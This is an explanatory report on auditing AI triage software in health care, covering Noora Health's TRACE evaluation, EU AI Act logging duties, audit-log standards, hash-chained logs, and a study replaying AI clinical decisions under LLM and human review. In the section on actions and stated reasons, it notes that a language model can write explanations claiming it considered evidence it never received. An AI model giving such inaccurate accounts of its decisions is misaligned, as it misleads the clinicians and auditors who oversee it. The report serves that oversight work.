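TRACE missed 19% of emergencies (28 cases; 95% confidence interval about 13% to 26%). Noora counts anyone who needs immediate in-person care as an emergency, so not all of these patients were in danger of dying. Still, 19% is a high miss rate for a tool meant to find emergencies, and a service that presented TRACE as a safety net would overstate what it does.

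TRACE is still much better than the first version, which missed 64 emergencies. On this test, TRACE caught 36 more emergencies but also raised 29 more false alarms, even though false alarms were one of the reasons for the redesign. Some of the gain in emergencies caught comes from flagging more messages, 192 instead of 127. If Noora had picked those 65 extra messages at random from the ones the first version left unflagged, it would have caught about 14 more emergencies, so most of the gain comes from better choices about which messages to flag.

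TRACE missed 13 of 54 emergencies in routine antenatal care, which accounted for nearly half of its 28 misses. Among women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, it missed 3 of 32. The clinicians may have written broader rules for the high-risk group, as they had for blood pressure, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

The improvement came from writing down the clinicians' decision tree, not from separating extraction from rules. The LLM with the rules in its prompt caught four more emergencies than TRACE and raised 14 more false alarms, but these differences could be chance. The separation makes errors easier to trace and costs about one and a half times as much per message, which is still less than a tenth of a cent. Jagga and colleagues conclude that auditability brings no measurable loss of quality. That is fair, but a test with 147 emergencies could easily miss a loss of a few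 percentage points.

Two of Noora's clinicians independently labelled all 769 messages in the full dataset, including the 427 test messages, using the same patient information as the software. They agreed on 83% of messages (a kappa of 0.626). For the other 130 or so, the senior clinician's label became the final one. TRACE matched the final label on 76% of the test messages, not far below the agreement between the two clinicians.

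The labels also follow the same in-house protocol as the rules, so the test measures how well TRACE applies Noora's definition of an emergency, not whether the patients it flags are in danger. The first version was not given the full protocol, which probably explains part of its low score. Testing against the protocol makes sense for Noora, whose nurses are supposed to follow it, but another service could get quite different results.

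The people who built TRACE also designed the test and wrote the paper. Nine of the ten authors work for Noora, and the tenth works for The Agency Fund, which supports Noora's AI projects through an accelerator programme. On the scale used for the other cases, this is a vendor's own test, although the vendor is a charity. The paper reports an unflattering miss rate and gives examples of errors, which makes it more credible than most announcements of this kind. The team also plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp chatbot. Stanford Impact Labs is funding a study by Stanford and Noora researchers of AI in the messaging service, which will look at response times and health outcomes.

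### The same idea with telephone guidelines

Noora's clinicians had to write their own rules, but telephone nurses in many countries already work from published ones. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the Schmitt-Thompson guidelines, a commercial set for telephone triage. An LLM reads the note a nurse writes during a call, selects one of 314 adult guidelines, and answers each of the guideline's questions with true or false. The questions are in order of urgency, and the first "true" determines the recommendation, so an auditor can see which question decided the case.

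ALLMTS gave the right recommendation in 95% of 566 written cases, compared with 47% for the same LLM without the guidelines. The LLM got 90% right when it had the selected guideline in its prompt and made the decision itself. As at Noora, most of the improvement came from giving the model written rules, and executing them separately added much less.

The 95% accuracy is hard to generalise because the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the cases, and it designed each one to test a particular question in a guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. On two sets of vignettes from outside researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts considered those vignettes too sparse to triage without asking a further question. The missing detail is a reasonable excuse for ALLMTS, which reads nurses' notes, but it would be a poor one for a system that deals with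 patients directly, since patients often leave things out.

Neither ALLMTS nor TRACE can ask for missing information. ALLMTS treats anything a note does not mention as absent, so a note that omits whether a patient vomited blood gets the same answer as one that rules it out, although a nurse would treat the two differently. Under Noora's rules, abdominal pain is not an emergency by itself but becomes one with vaginal bleeding. If a woman mentions only the pain, TRACE will neither flag her nor ask about bleeding. A wrong due date in her record could do similar harm by making the program treat reduced fetal movement as a first-trimester symptom.

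Fixed rules also cannot catch an emergency that nobody thought to include. An LLM that judges the whole message might catch it, and a service can use both methods. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes another Indian chatbot, which checks each message against rules and a list of typical symptom descriptions. If neither finds an emergency, the LLM that writes the reply can still flag one. Together these steps caught 78 of 90 emergencies (86.7%) in a test with 150 written cases. This figure is not comparable with TRACE's 81% because the cases were different. The extra check still seems sensible, although when the LLM flags an emergency, no rule explains why.

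An audit trail that names the deciding question is of little use to an outside auditor who can't read that question, and the Schmitt-Thompson guidelines, which contain the questions, are proprietary. The paper on TRACE prints only examples of its rules, so a full audit would also need Noora's cooperation.

### Finding the emergencies that nobody flagged

TRACE had triaged 152,421 live messages by the time Jagga and colleagues wrote their paper, and had flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as false alarms. They did not report more missed emergencies than with the earlier version, but the paper does not give the number of reports for either version.

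The live figures do not fit the test results well. In the test, TRACE flagged 26% of the messages that were not emergencies, a higher share than it flags of all messages in live use. Live messages must therefore be easier to sort, on the whole, than the test messages. False alarms also made up 38% of the flagged messages in the test, about twice the share that nurses report in live use. Easier messages may explain some of this gap, but nurses may also leave many false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues do not treat the nurses' labels as definitive, because nurses work under time pressure and can make mistakes.

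Missed emergencies are even more likely to go unreported. A nurse has a reason to check a message that TRACE flags, but she has to notice an unflagged emergency herself, perhaps hours later and among hundreds of routine questions. The missing flag may also make her less suspicious. Even if she recognises the emergency and sends the patient to hospital, she may forget to report the software's mistake. If nurses come to trust the new version more than the old one, reports could fall while missed emergencies rise. Noora intends to check whether the nurses' corrections are right, but that will not find missed emergencies that no nurse corrected.

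The evaluation by Jha and colleagues has the same gap. Their chatbot sent a fixed reply to 17 of 781 real messages, and experts checked whether those 17 replies were appropriate. All four emergency replies were. This check would miss most false negatives, which are emergencies the system did not escalate, because they would be among the other 764 messages. The paper still reports "0 false negatives". In a separate review of 59 ordinary answers, the experts found no serious safety problems, but with so few answers, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as 6%.

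The remedy is to have clinicians label a random sample of the messages that the software did not flag. Every unflagged message from the chosen period must have the same chance of selection, including those that a nurse has already answered and closed. The period should cover only one version of the rules.

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical example, that Noora draws 1,000 messages at random from the roughly 123,900 that TRACE left unflagged, and that clinicians find 5 emergencies among them. The estimated number of missed emergencies is then

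5 / 1,000 × 123,900 ≈ 620

The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.16% to 1.16%, or about 200 to 1,440 missed emergencies. If the nurses judged the flagged messages correctly, about 23,500 of them were true emergencies, which would put TRACE's live recall at about 97%, with a range of 94% to 99%.

That would be far better than the test result, and a sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish the two. If live recall were 81%, TRACE would have missed about 5,500 emergencies, and the sample should contain about 44 of them instead of 5. A sample of 100 would be less useful because, at a true rate of 5 in 1,000, it would have a 61% chance of containing no missed emergencies. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained none, there could still be about 370 missed emergencies among the 123,900 messages.

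Reviewers' errors matter more in this kind of audit than in an ordinary test because emergencies are so rare in the sample. If reviewers wrongly label one routine message in 200 as an emergency, they will produce 5 false findings in 1,000 messages, enough to account for the whole result in the example. Two clinicians should therefore read every message independently, without seeing TRACE's decision or the nurse's reply, and then discuss their disagreements. The sample should also include some flagged messages so that the reviewers cannot assume TRACE classified every message as routine.

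Reviewing 1,000 messages would take considerable effort for Noora, whose clinicians' limited time kept the whole dataset to 769. Noora could make better use of that time by choosing messages from TRACE's records. Messages from which the model extracted a symptom but to which no rule applied probably contain more missed emergencies than messages with no extracted symptoms. Noora could sample the first group more heavily, as long as it multiplies the rate in each group by the size of that group before adding the results. It would still need to sample the second group, which includes emergencies whose symptoms the model fails to extract or the vocabulary lacks.

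Labels based on the message alone still can't show what happened to the patient. Noora could phone some of the families in the sample a few days later to find out, which might also uncover emergencies that the original message did not mention. Outside clinicians would make the audit more independent, but Noora's agreements with the Indian government forbid it to send patient data to commercial labelling companies. The clinicians would probably have to come from a partner hospital or university and read the messages on Noora's own systems.

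## The EU AI Act and health-record standards: what a log must hold

Noora Health can trace many of its software's mistakes because its engineers chose to store the result of each step. The EU AI Act will require many triage systems to keep logs, though the company that builds the system will decide most of what they contain. These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so no triage system has to meet them yet.

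### Two ways for triage software to count as high-risk

The Act applies these duties only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that qualify, including AI that classifies emergency calls, AI that sets priorities in dispatching emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (European Union, 2024). Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

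The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for companies, shows how the Commission interprets Annex III. Its high-risk examples include software that prioritises patients in emergency departments, a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, and a tool that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition. A human call-taker still makes the decision in the last example, so keeping a human in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Software that only schedules appointments or transcribes emergency calls falls outside this Annex III entry.

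The Commission's examples of patient triage cover only software that does not perform clinical assessment or diagnosis. Presumably it expects software that does assess patients to be regulated as a medical device. TriageGO, which calculates a patient's risk of death from vital signs and other data, would probably count as a medical device if its maker sold it in Europe.

The online forms that general practices use are harder to classify. They are not designed for emergencies, although some patients report emergencies through them. Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public services, including healthcare. A form used to decide who gets an appointment at a public clinic might fall under that entry.

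### When an outside body must take part

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For emergency triage software that is not a medical device, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. Article 43(2) prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for every use in Annex III except biometrics, and the Omnibus confirms that outside bodies currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems.

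Who certifies medical device software depends on its risk class. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves, but software in class IIa or above needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Under device law, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or above. The notified body checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements, including logging, as part of the device assessment. If a system is both a device and on the Annex III list, the provider follows the device procedure.

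| Triage software | Duties start | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage, not a medical device | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Emergency triage, class I device | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Other triage, device in class IIa or above | 2 August 2028 | A notified body |
| Emergency triage, device in class IIa or above | Unclear | A notified body |

The last row is unclear because such a system is high-risk by both routes and the Omnibus sets no separate date for it. A cautious provider would plan for the earlier of the two routes' dates.

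A vendor can therefore gain a lot by describing its product as a tool that only orders a queue, because if the description holds, no outsider checks the product before it goes on sale. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the vendor's promotional material and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documents. A company that advertises "clinical-grade triage" would struggle to argue that its software makes no clinical assessment, even if the instructions say so.

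Notified bodies also have to be competent to judge this kind of software. Under certain conditions, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess medical devices assess high-risk AI too, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also lists codes for the technologies a body may assess, with one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including agentic AI. A hospital could ask which codes its vendor's notified body holds.

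Some systems will be exempt from these duties for years. If a provider puts a triage system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change. It should count as one, given how much ChatGPT's triage advice varied from one version to the next.

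The Commission may also reduce the duties on device makers. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. This power covers the provider's duties on logging, instructions and oversight, but not Article 26, which sets the duties of hospitals and other users.

### What the Act requires

Five articles of the Act matter most for auditing a triage system. A "deployer" under the Act is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses a system under its own authority.

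| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | Which fields to record for a triage decision |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs | Any minimum accuracy |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it | Whether a person must approve each decision first |
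| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | How much longer a medical case needs |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | How many decisions anyone must review |

Article 14 does not require a human in the loop. A service in which the software acts alone while a nurse watches a dashboard could comply, provided the nurse can understand, override and stop it. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a vendor's statement that its product meets the Act's oversight rules whether a nurse sees the advice before the patient does.

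VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs required by Article 12: detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and helping deployers to monitor its use. The Act sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, which must include the identity of the people who verified a match. It does not require a triage system's log to name the nurse who confirmed that a patient could stay at home.

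Six months is a short time to keep logs in medicine. If a delay in treatment harms a newborn's brain, the family may not learn the extent of the harm until the child is a few years old. National rules on medical records may require longer storage, but it is uncertain whether they cover a vendor's prompts and tool calls.

Because each party must keep only the logs "under its control", the vendor may hold the conversation and the model's output while the hospital holds the nurse's decision. Both can comply and still be unable to reconstruct the case unless their records share an identifier, so the contract should require one.

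Authorities can demand the provider's logs under Article 21, but the Act gives independent researchers no such right, so they need the provider's or the hospital's consent.

### What the logging standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. CEN, a European standards body, is preparing one specifically for Article 12 (prEN 18229-1), which relies on another that the international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing (ISO/IEC 24970). In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

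ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, defines auditability as the capability to collect evidence about an AI system's operation and make it available for an audit. A log entry can contain a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event, but the provider chooses which events to log based on risk and must justify its choice in the technical documentation.

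According to VDE's summary, that draft mainly requires logs to capture error codes, failed operations and recovery steps. This helps engineers find out why a service crashed. A missed emergency usually produces no error code, because the software runs normally and gives the wrong advice. A provider that logged errors in detail but ordinary decisions only briefly would have the least information about the most important cases, such as missed emergencies.

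CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft from May 2026, comes closer to what an outsider needs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, how the system was functioning. But the reconstruction only has to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system could pass that check even if nobody could explain why it sent a particular patient home. The draft is stricter than the Act on storage, because where harm could be irreversible, it requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Triage errors can kill, so a triage provider could hardly argue that this rule does not apply.

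Health care already has older rules and standards for logging. The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a format for exchanging health data that includes two relevant record types, AuditEvent and Provenance. IHE, an initiative that coordinates the use of such standards, has an audit-trail profile called ATNA. In the United States, the HIPAA security rule requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information.

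| Standard or rule | What it records | What it leaves out for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR AuditEvent | Who did what to which data, when, from which system, and whether it succeeded | The prompt, the model's settings, and steps that touch no health data |
| FHIR Provenance | Who or what created or changed an entry in the record, when, and from which sources | Advice that never became an entry, and sources the agent read but did not cite |
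| IHE ATNA | Security events, which each system sends to a protected central store | The clinical content of the agent's decision |
| HIPAA audit controls | Activity in systems with electronic health information | Any list of fields, so the organisation decides what to record |

These standards were designed mainly to record who opened or changed a patient's file. Such records are still useful, because an audit log in the hospital's own system can show independently that an agent read a medication list at 9:03. AuditEvent and Provenance can also name software as the actor, and developers can add fields to both. But if two companies add different fields, an auditor cannot compare their logs, and neither format requires any extra fields.

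Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the audit logs of health-record systems do not capture the use of AI models. To close this gap, they propose a format called MedLog, which creates one record each time anything calls a model. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. When an agent takes several steps, a shared run number links the records.

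The MedLog format was tried in four places, though not for emergency triage. In an intensive care unit in Bern, it recorded an AI model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, so the hospital suppressed alarms during that hour. The records also revealed an error that bedside staff could not see. The longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower the model's predicted risk, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A triage system that treats missing information as a sign of low risk would fail in the same way, and only records of cases where it raised no alarm would reveal the error.

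MedLog's weak point for triage is that its most detailed field, internal artifacts, is optional. To save storage, an organisation may collect detailed traces only for a random sample of cases or only for those that look risky. Selecting cases by apparent risk would be a mistake in triage, because those the software wrongly rated as low-risk would have the least detailed records.

### A sufficient record of one decision

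None of these standards guarantees that an outsider can reconstruct a triage decision. The invented record below would probably make that possible. In it, a 61-year-old woman writes to her clinic about heartburn. An AI agent questions her, checks her health record, looks for an appointment and recommends a level of urgency, which a nurse has to approve.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision 48213, steps 1 to 7, linked to the clinic's contact number |
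| Model version | Dated version of the model, with its reasoning setting |
| Prompt version | Prompt 3.4 and triage rules 12, with the full text of both in an archive |
| Inputs | The patient's six messages and the agent's questions in their original wording, with times |
| Retrieved records | Medication list as it stood at 9:03:40 |
| Tool calls | Medication list: received. Last heart tracing: no answer after five seconds. Appointment search: Wednesday, 15:20 |
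| Output | "See a doctor within 48 hours", with the text drafted for the patient |
| Reviewer | Nurse 112, who saw the recommendation and all six messages |
| Time spent | Opened the case at 9:06:30 and decided at 9:07:12 (42 seconds) |
| Change made | Raised to "emergency department now"; reason given: jaw pain and sweating |
| Delivery | Patient received the final advice at 9:07:20 |
| Outcome | Added later from the hospital's records |

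The log has to include failed requests. This agent never received the patient's last heart tracing, and an auditor who saw only the successful requests might assume that nobody had looked for it. The log also has to preserve what the agent read, because the medication list may have changed by the time of the audit. A link to the list is enough only if the health-record system keeps old versions. Likewise, recording the prompt as "version 3.4" is enough only if the company keeps the text of that version. For a voice agent, the log should include the audio, because a transcript can hide a word that the software misheard.

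The delivery time shows whether the nurse was in the loop. The case was open on her screen for 42 seconds, but she may have spent less time reading it. When a nurse accepts a recommendation, the log should contain an explicit "no change", because an empty field could also mean that nobody reviewed the case. MedLog has no separate field for review time, but organisations can attach health-record system traces of what a clinician did after seeing the output.

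An auditor should be able to understand the case without running the model again. The model's owner may have retired that version, and a language model can give different answers to the same input. Rerunning the model is a useful extra test where it is still possible.

Such a record is also a detailed account of someone's illness. Data protection law requires a reason for keeping each item and limits on who can see it, so a company may object that the law forbids it to keep so much. The company can meet much of this concern by keeping the conversation in a protected store and putting only a reference to it in the general log, as MedLog does for inputs that are too large to copy.

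### Reconstructing ten random cases

A buyer can check whether a vendor's logs meet this standard without reading any technical documentation. The check requires one person who understands triage and has no stake in the product.

1. The auditor obtains a list of one month's contacts from a system that the vendor does not control, such as the clinic's telephone exchange, and draws ten at random.
2. The vendor and the clinic hand over their log records for those ten contacts within a day and add no explanations.
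3. For each case, the auditor writes down what the patient reported, which versions were running, what the agent read and did, what it recommended, who reviewed it and for how long, what that person changed, and when the advice reached the patient.
4. The auditor compares this account with other evidence, such as call recordings, the health-record system's audit log and the appointment book.
5. A case passes if the records answer every question and the other evidence does not contradict them.

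Auditors have to sample cases from the clinic's list of contacts because a sample from the vendor's log could never include a case missing from that log. Asking for the records at short notice makes it harder to tidy them up first. Two auditors could also reconstruct the same cases separately, and any differences between their accounts would show where the records are ambiguous.

Ten cases are enough to expose a poor log. If 30% of decisions cannot be reconstructed, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If 10% cannot be reconstructed, the chance falls to 65%. A vendor that passes all ten could still have gaps in up to 26% of its decisions, by the same calculation used for August AI's perfect score. To bring that limit below 5%, the auditor would need 59 cases without a failure.

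Ten random contacts will also usually include no emergencies. If 2% of contacts are emergencies, the chance of drawing none is 82%. The auditor should therefore add a second group, drawn from patients admitted to hospital as emergencies soon after contacting the clinic, and report its results separately. These cases are more likely to involve transfers and overrides, which are the hardest steps to log.

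A pass means only that the vendor's decisions can be checked. Determining whether they were right requires an error audit, which needs a much larger sample, as at Noora Health.

### Detecting changes to the log

After a patient dies, someone at the company might be tempted to change the logged advice from "within 48 hours" to "emergency department now". A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

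In a hash-chained log, each record's code also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number *i*, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Suppose a log has five records and someone alters the third. When an auditor recalculates the codes, the third no longer matches the stored h₃, and the fourth and fifth no longer match h₄ and h₅, because each code is calculated from the one before.

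A vendor that controls the whole log could recalculate h₃, h₄ and h₅ and store the new codes, and the chain would look valid. Someone outside the company therefore has to hold a copy of the latest code. The vendor could send it to the hospital every night, since the code is only 32 bytes long and does not reveal the patients' data. If the vendor later alters an old record, the recalculated chain will not lead to the code that the hospital holds. The hospital can also use its copy to detect the deletion of the most recent records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. It cannot detect changes made before the nightly code is sent, so the vendor should send codes more often if a day is too long.

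The chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. If the software fails to record the third of five decisions, the fourth simply follows the second:

h = H(h₂ ‖ r₄)

Every code in this chain is correct because no code ever depended on the missing record. Checking the codes also won't reveal an entry that was false from the start. If the software logs that a nurse approved the advice when she had only closed a pop-up window, the codes will still be correct.

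Finding missing records requires comparing the log with another system. If the telephone exchange counted 1,000 calls in a week and the triage log contains 997, three are missing and can be identified from the exchange's records. MedLog reduces accidental gaps by writing its first message when a model call begins, so a crash partway through still leaves a trace. This does not help if a developer connects the agent to a model in a way that bypasses the logger.

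Hash chains can also conflict with the duty to delete personal data, since removing a record breaks the chain. Developers can avoid this by hashing each record with a random number and chaining only the resulting hashes. They can then delete a record and its random number and still verify the rest of the chain. Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act do not mention tampering, but the ISO/IEC draft lists checks for it among the tasks logging can involve.

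### Actions and stated reasons

Many AI systems also store an explanation of each decision, which vendors often present as the main part of the audit trail. This explanation is a different kind of evidence from a log of actions. If a request for a heart tracing fails, the software that sent it records "last heart tracing: no answer after five seconds". The language model writes the explanation, and it can write "I considered the patient's cardiac history" even if it received no history.

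The agent's explanation can disagree with its log of actions, and then the log is the better evidence. In the invented case, an explanation that mentioned a normal heart tracing would be false, because the agent never received one. An auditor can use the log to refute a stated reason but not to confirm it. Even if the tracing had arrived and the explanation described it correctly, the model might have made its recommendation for some other reason.

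Auditors can better find out what influenced a decision by changing one detail and running the same model version again. They could remove the jaw pain from the woman's messages, run the original and edited cases 20 times each, and compare the recommendations. If the recommendations hardly differ, the model gave little weight to the jaw pain in this case, even if the symptom appeared in its explanation. This test requires the exact inputs, prompt and model version, which is another reason to log them.

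Fixed rules such as Noora's are an exception, because the name of the rule that applied shows both what the program did and the actual reason for its decision.

Stated reasons are still worth keeping, because an auditor can use them to decide where to look. Noori and colleagues classify a model's reasoning traces as internal artifacts and the explanations meant for clinicians as outputs, which at least keeps both separate from the inputs and the user's identity. The escalation record that Infinitus describes includes the model's reasoning but not the software version or what a nurse did next, so an auditor with only this record could not complete the reconstruction test.

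## Auditing an agent's successive decisions and its human reviewers

With a good log, an auditor can reconstruct each step an agent took and everything a nurse changed, but still has to establish whether the steps were safe and whether the nurse would have stopped a dangerous one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps of AI systems that advised on hospital patients. In one hospital's cases, more than half of the correct final diagnoses came after at least one decision that could have harmed the patient. Evidence about human reviewers comes mainly from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong AI advice.

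### Replaying a hospital stay

Chen and colleagues used 300 cases: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 similar admissions from MIMIC-IV (a research database of US hospital records), and 108 written cases from the public benchmark ASCENT. None of these is a triage case, but the method would suit any agent that makes several decisions about the same patient.

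The researchers divided each hospital stay into checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day with new results. At each checkpoint, the AI system saw the results available by then and its own earlier decisions. It had to name the likely diagnosis, the tests and treatment the patient needed, and where the patient should go next. It did not see the hospital doctors' assessments or plans, although in 79 of the 96 Chinese cases the admission note included the referring outpatient doctor's diagnosis.

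The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. Five were single models: GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The other two were agentic workflows in which three simulated specialists make proposals, a critic looks for errors and a lead physician decides. On the other two sets, the researchers tested only the four systems they could run on their own computers. MIMIC-IV's terms of use prohibit sending its records to public model services, so the systems hospitals are most likely to buy are the hardest to test on that data.

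The researchers also gave the five single models the complete record at once, instead of releasing the evidence in stages, and asked what they would have decided earlier. In about half of these intermediate decisions, the models relied on results that did not yet exist. Their final diagnoses were no better, and the share of stays with a clinically unacceptable decision, as scored by the language model, rose from 55% to 89%. An auditor who reruns a triage decision must therefore leave out all evidence that arrived after it.

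### How a correct diagnosis can follow a dangerous decision

Each decision received two scores. Potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (a credible risk of death or permanent injury), and a score of 2 or more makes a decision "potentially unsafe". Clinical validity runs from 2 (acceptable) through 1 (not the best choice, but defensible) to 0 (unacceptable). The scores are separate because a decision can be unjustified but harmless, such as ordering an unnecessary blood test. A decision takes the worst score among its parts, including any necessary action the system left out.

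Chen and colleagues will not release the patients' records, so the case below is invented. It combines two errors they mention: failing to give an anti-clotting drug on the first day, and planning to send a high-risk patient home too early.

| Checkpoint | New evidence | System's decision | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Chest tightness for two weeks, worse today; normal heart tracing | Repeat the tracing, test the blood for heart damage, keep the patient in hospital | 0 |
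| Day 1 | Blood test shows heart damage | Stable angina; no drug against clotting; discharge tomorrow morning | 3 |
| Day 2 | X-ray of the heart's arteries shows one nearly blocked | Heart attack; start the drug and open the artery | 0 |

A test that scored only the final diagnosis would give this system full marks. But if the hospital had followed the system's day 1 advice, the patient would have been on the way home when the X-ray was due. The system reached the right diagnosis because the hospital's doctors had ordered an examination it had not requested. Replays always have this weakness, because the evidence depends on what the real doctors did. The final diagnoses in the study are therefore probably better than they would have been if the systems had been in charge.

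A triage agent can give a caller the wrong advice and correct it within a few minutes. For example, it might tell the caller to book an appointment, ask one more question and then recommend the emergency department. The log ends with the right recommendation, but the caller may have hung up after the first one.

In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the stays that ended with an acceptable diagnosis contained at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%), and 24.8% contained an unacceptable one. The share with a potentially unsafe decision was 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the written cases. These figures cover systems of very different quality. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, and 35.2% of those contained a potentially unsafe decision. That is much lower than the average, but still high for a system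 that looks about 92% accurate when judged by its diagnoses alone.

Omitting urgent actions was the most common type of failure (42%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%). Omissions are hard to detect from a log because a test the agent never requested leaves no entry. To find them, an auditor needs a list of the actions that each kind of case requires, such as asking about breathing difficulty when a caller reports chest pain.

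### A language model as judge

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every decision. It received the documented final diagnosis and a physician-written guide to the disease, but not the identity of the system that had made the decision. A judge who knows how a case ended can easily fault earlier decisions unfairly, so the instructions restricted the model to the evidence available at the checkpoint. They also required it to accept reasonable alternatives and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support.

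The model still judged decisions far more severely than the clinicians did. It rated 50% of them potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' final verdicts. Agreement on this question was poor (kappa 0.21). Even when the model rated a decision as risking death or permanent injury, the clinicians gave a lower score 71% of the time.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by having clinicians score a sample of 300 complete stays, containing 1,372 decisions. Three annotators from a pool of ten scored each decision independently, and the researchers used the median score. If the scores were far apart, or an annotator disputed a critical decision, a senior physician resolved the disagreement. The researchers oversampled stays the model had marked as unsafe, then weighted each stay by the number of similar stays it represented.

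A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the model marks 80 stays as unsafe and 40 as safe. Clinicians review 20 of the 80, so each stands for four stays, and 5 of the 40, so each stands for eight. They find that 12 of the 20 and 1 of the 5 are really unsafe. The corrected estimate is

(12 × 4 + 1 × 8) / 120 = 47%

compared with 67% according to the model. The method corrects both false alarms and dangers that the model overlooked, so a triage service could use it to check thousands of logged decisions with a limited number of clinicians' hours. As in the audit suggested for Noora Health, the sample has to include unflagged cases.

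The correction's accuracy depends on the clinicians' judgement, and they disagreed widely. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.16 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, which is barely better than chance. Taking the median of three scores helps, but the chance of at least one mistake still grows with the number of decisions in a stay. If the clinicians wrongly marked one safe decision in ten as unsafe, and these mistakes were independent, 34% of stays with four decisions (1 − 0.9⁴) would appear to contain an unsafe one even if the system had made no errors.

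Senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the decisions that had not been referred to them, and changed only 2% of the ratings between safe and unsafe or between defensible and unacceptable. This agreement is weak evidence that the ratings were sound, because the physicians could see the annotators' scores and reasons. All three were also co-authors who had helped to define the criteria. No author lists an affiliation with a developer of the tested models, but the 55.2% depends on this panel's standard, and another panel might have reached a very different figure.

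Some developers build a language model into the product as a reviewer, but its log entries are not evidence of human review. *TriAgent* (2026) describes a triage system that logs every step and has a "Critique Agent" review the full record before it issues a recommendation. In a test on 1,000 emergency visits, with patient descriptions that a language model had written from real records, the system recognised 85% of the 334 critical cases and missed about 50. Cases that the system treats as emergencies skip the critic, so the critic would have to catch the ones it misses. The critic runs on the same language model as the other agents and may make the same mistakes. According to the paper, only a study involving clinicians can establish whether the system makes patients safer.

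### What happened after a correction

Chen and colleagues also tested whether oversight can return a system to safe decisions after an error. The overseer, itself a language model, received the evidence available when the error occurred, the wrong decision, and the judge's description of what was wrong with it. It then drafted a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reasons. People rated the results, but no doctor supervised the systems.

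The researchers let the same system continue from the first error in a stay with different kinds of feedback. The clinicians rated 150 such errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection without a reason | 24.8% | 19.7% |
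| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

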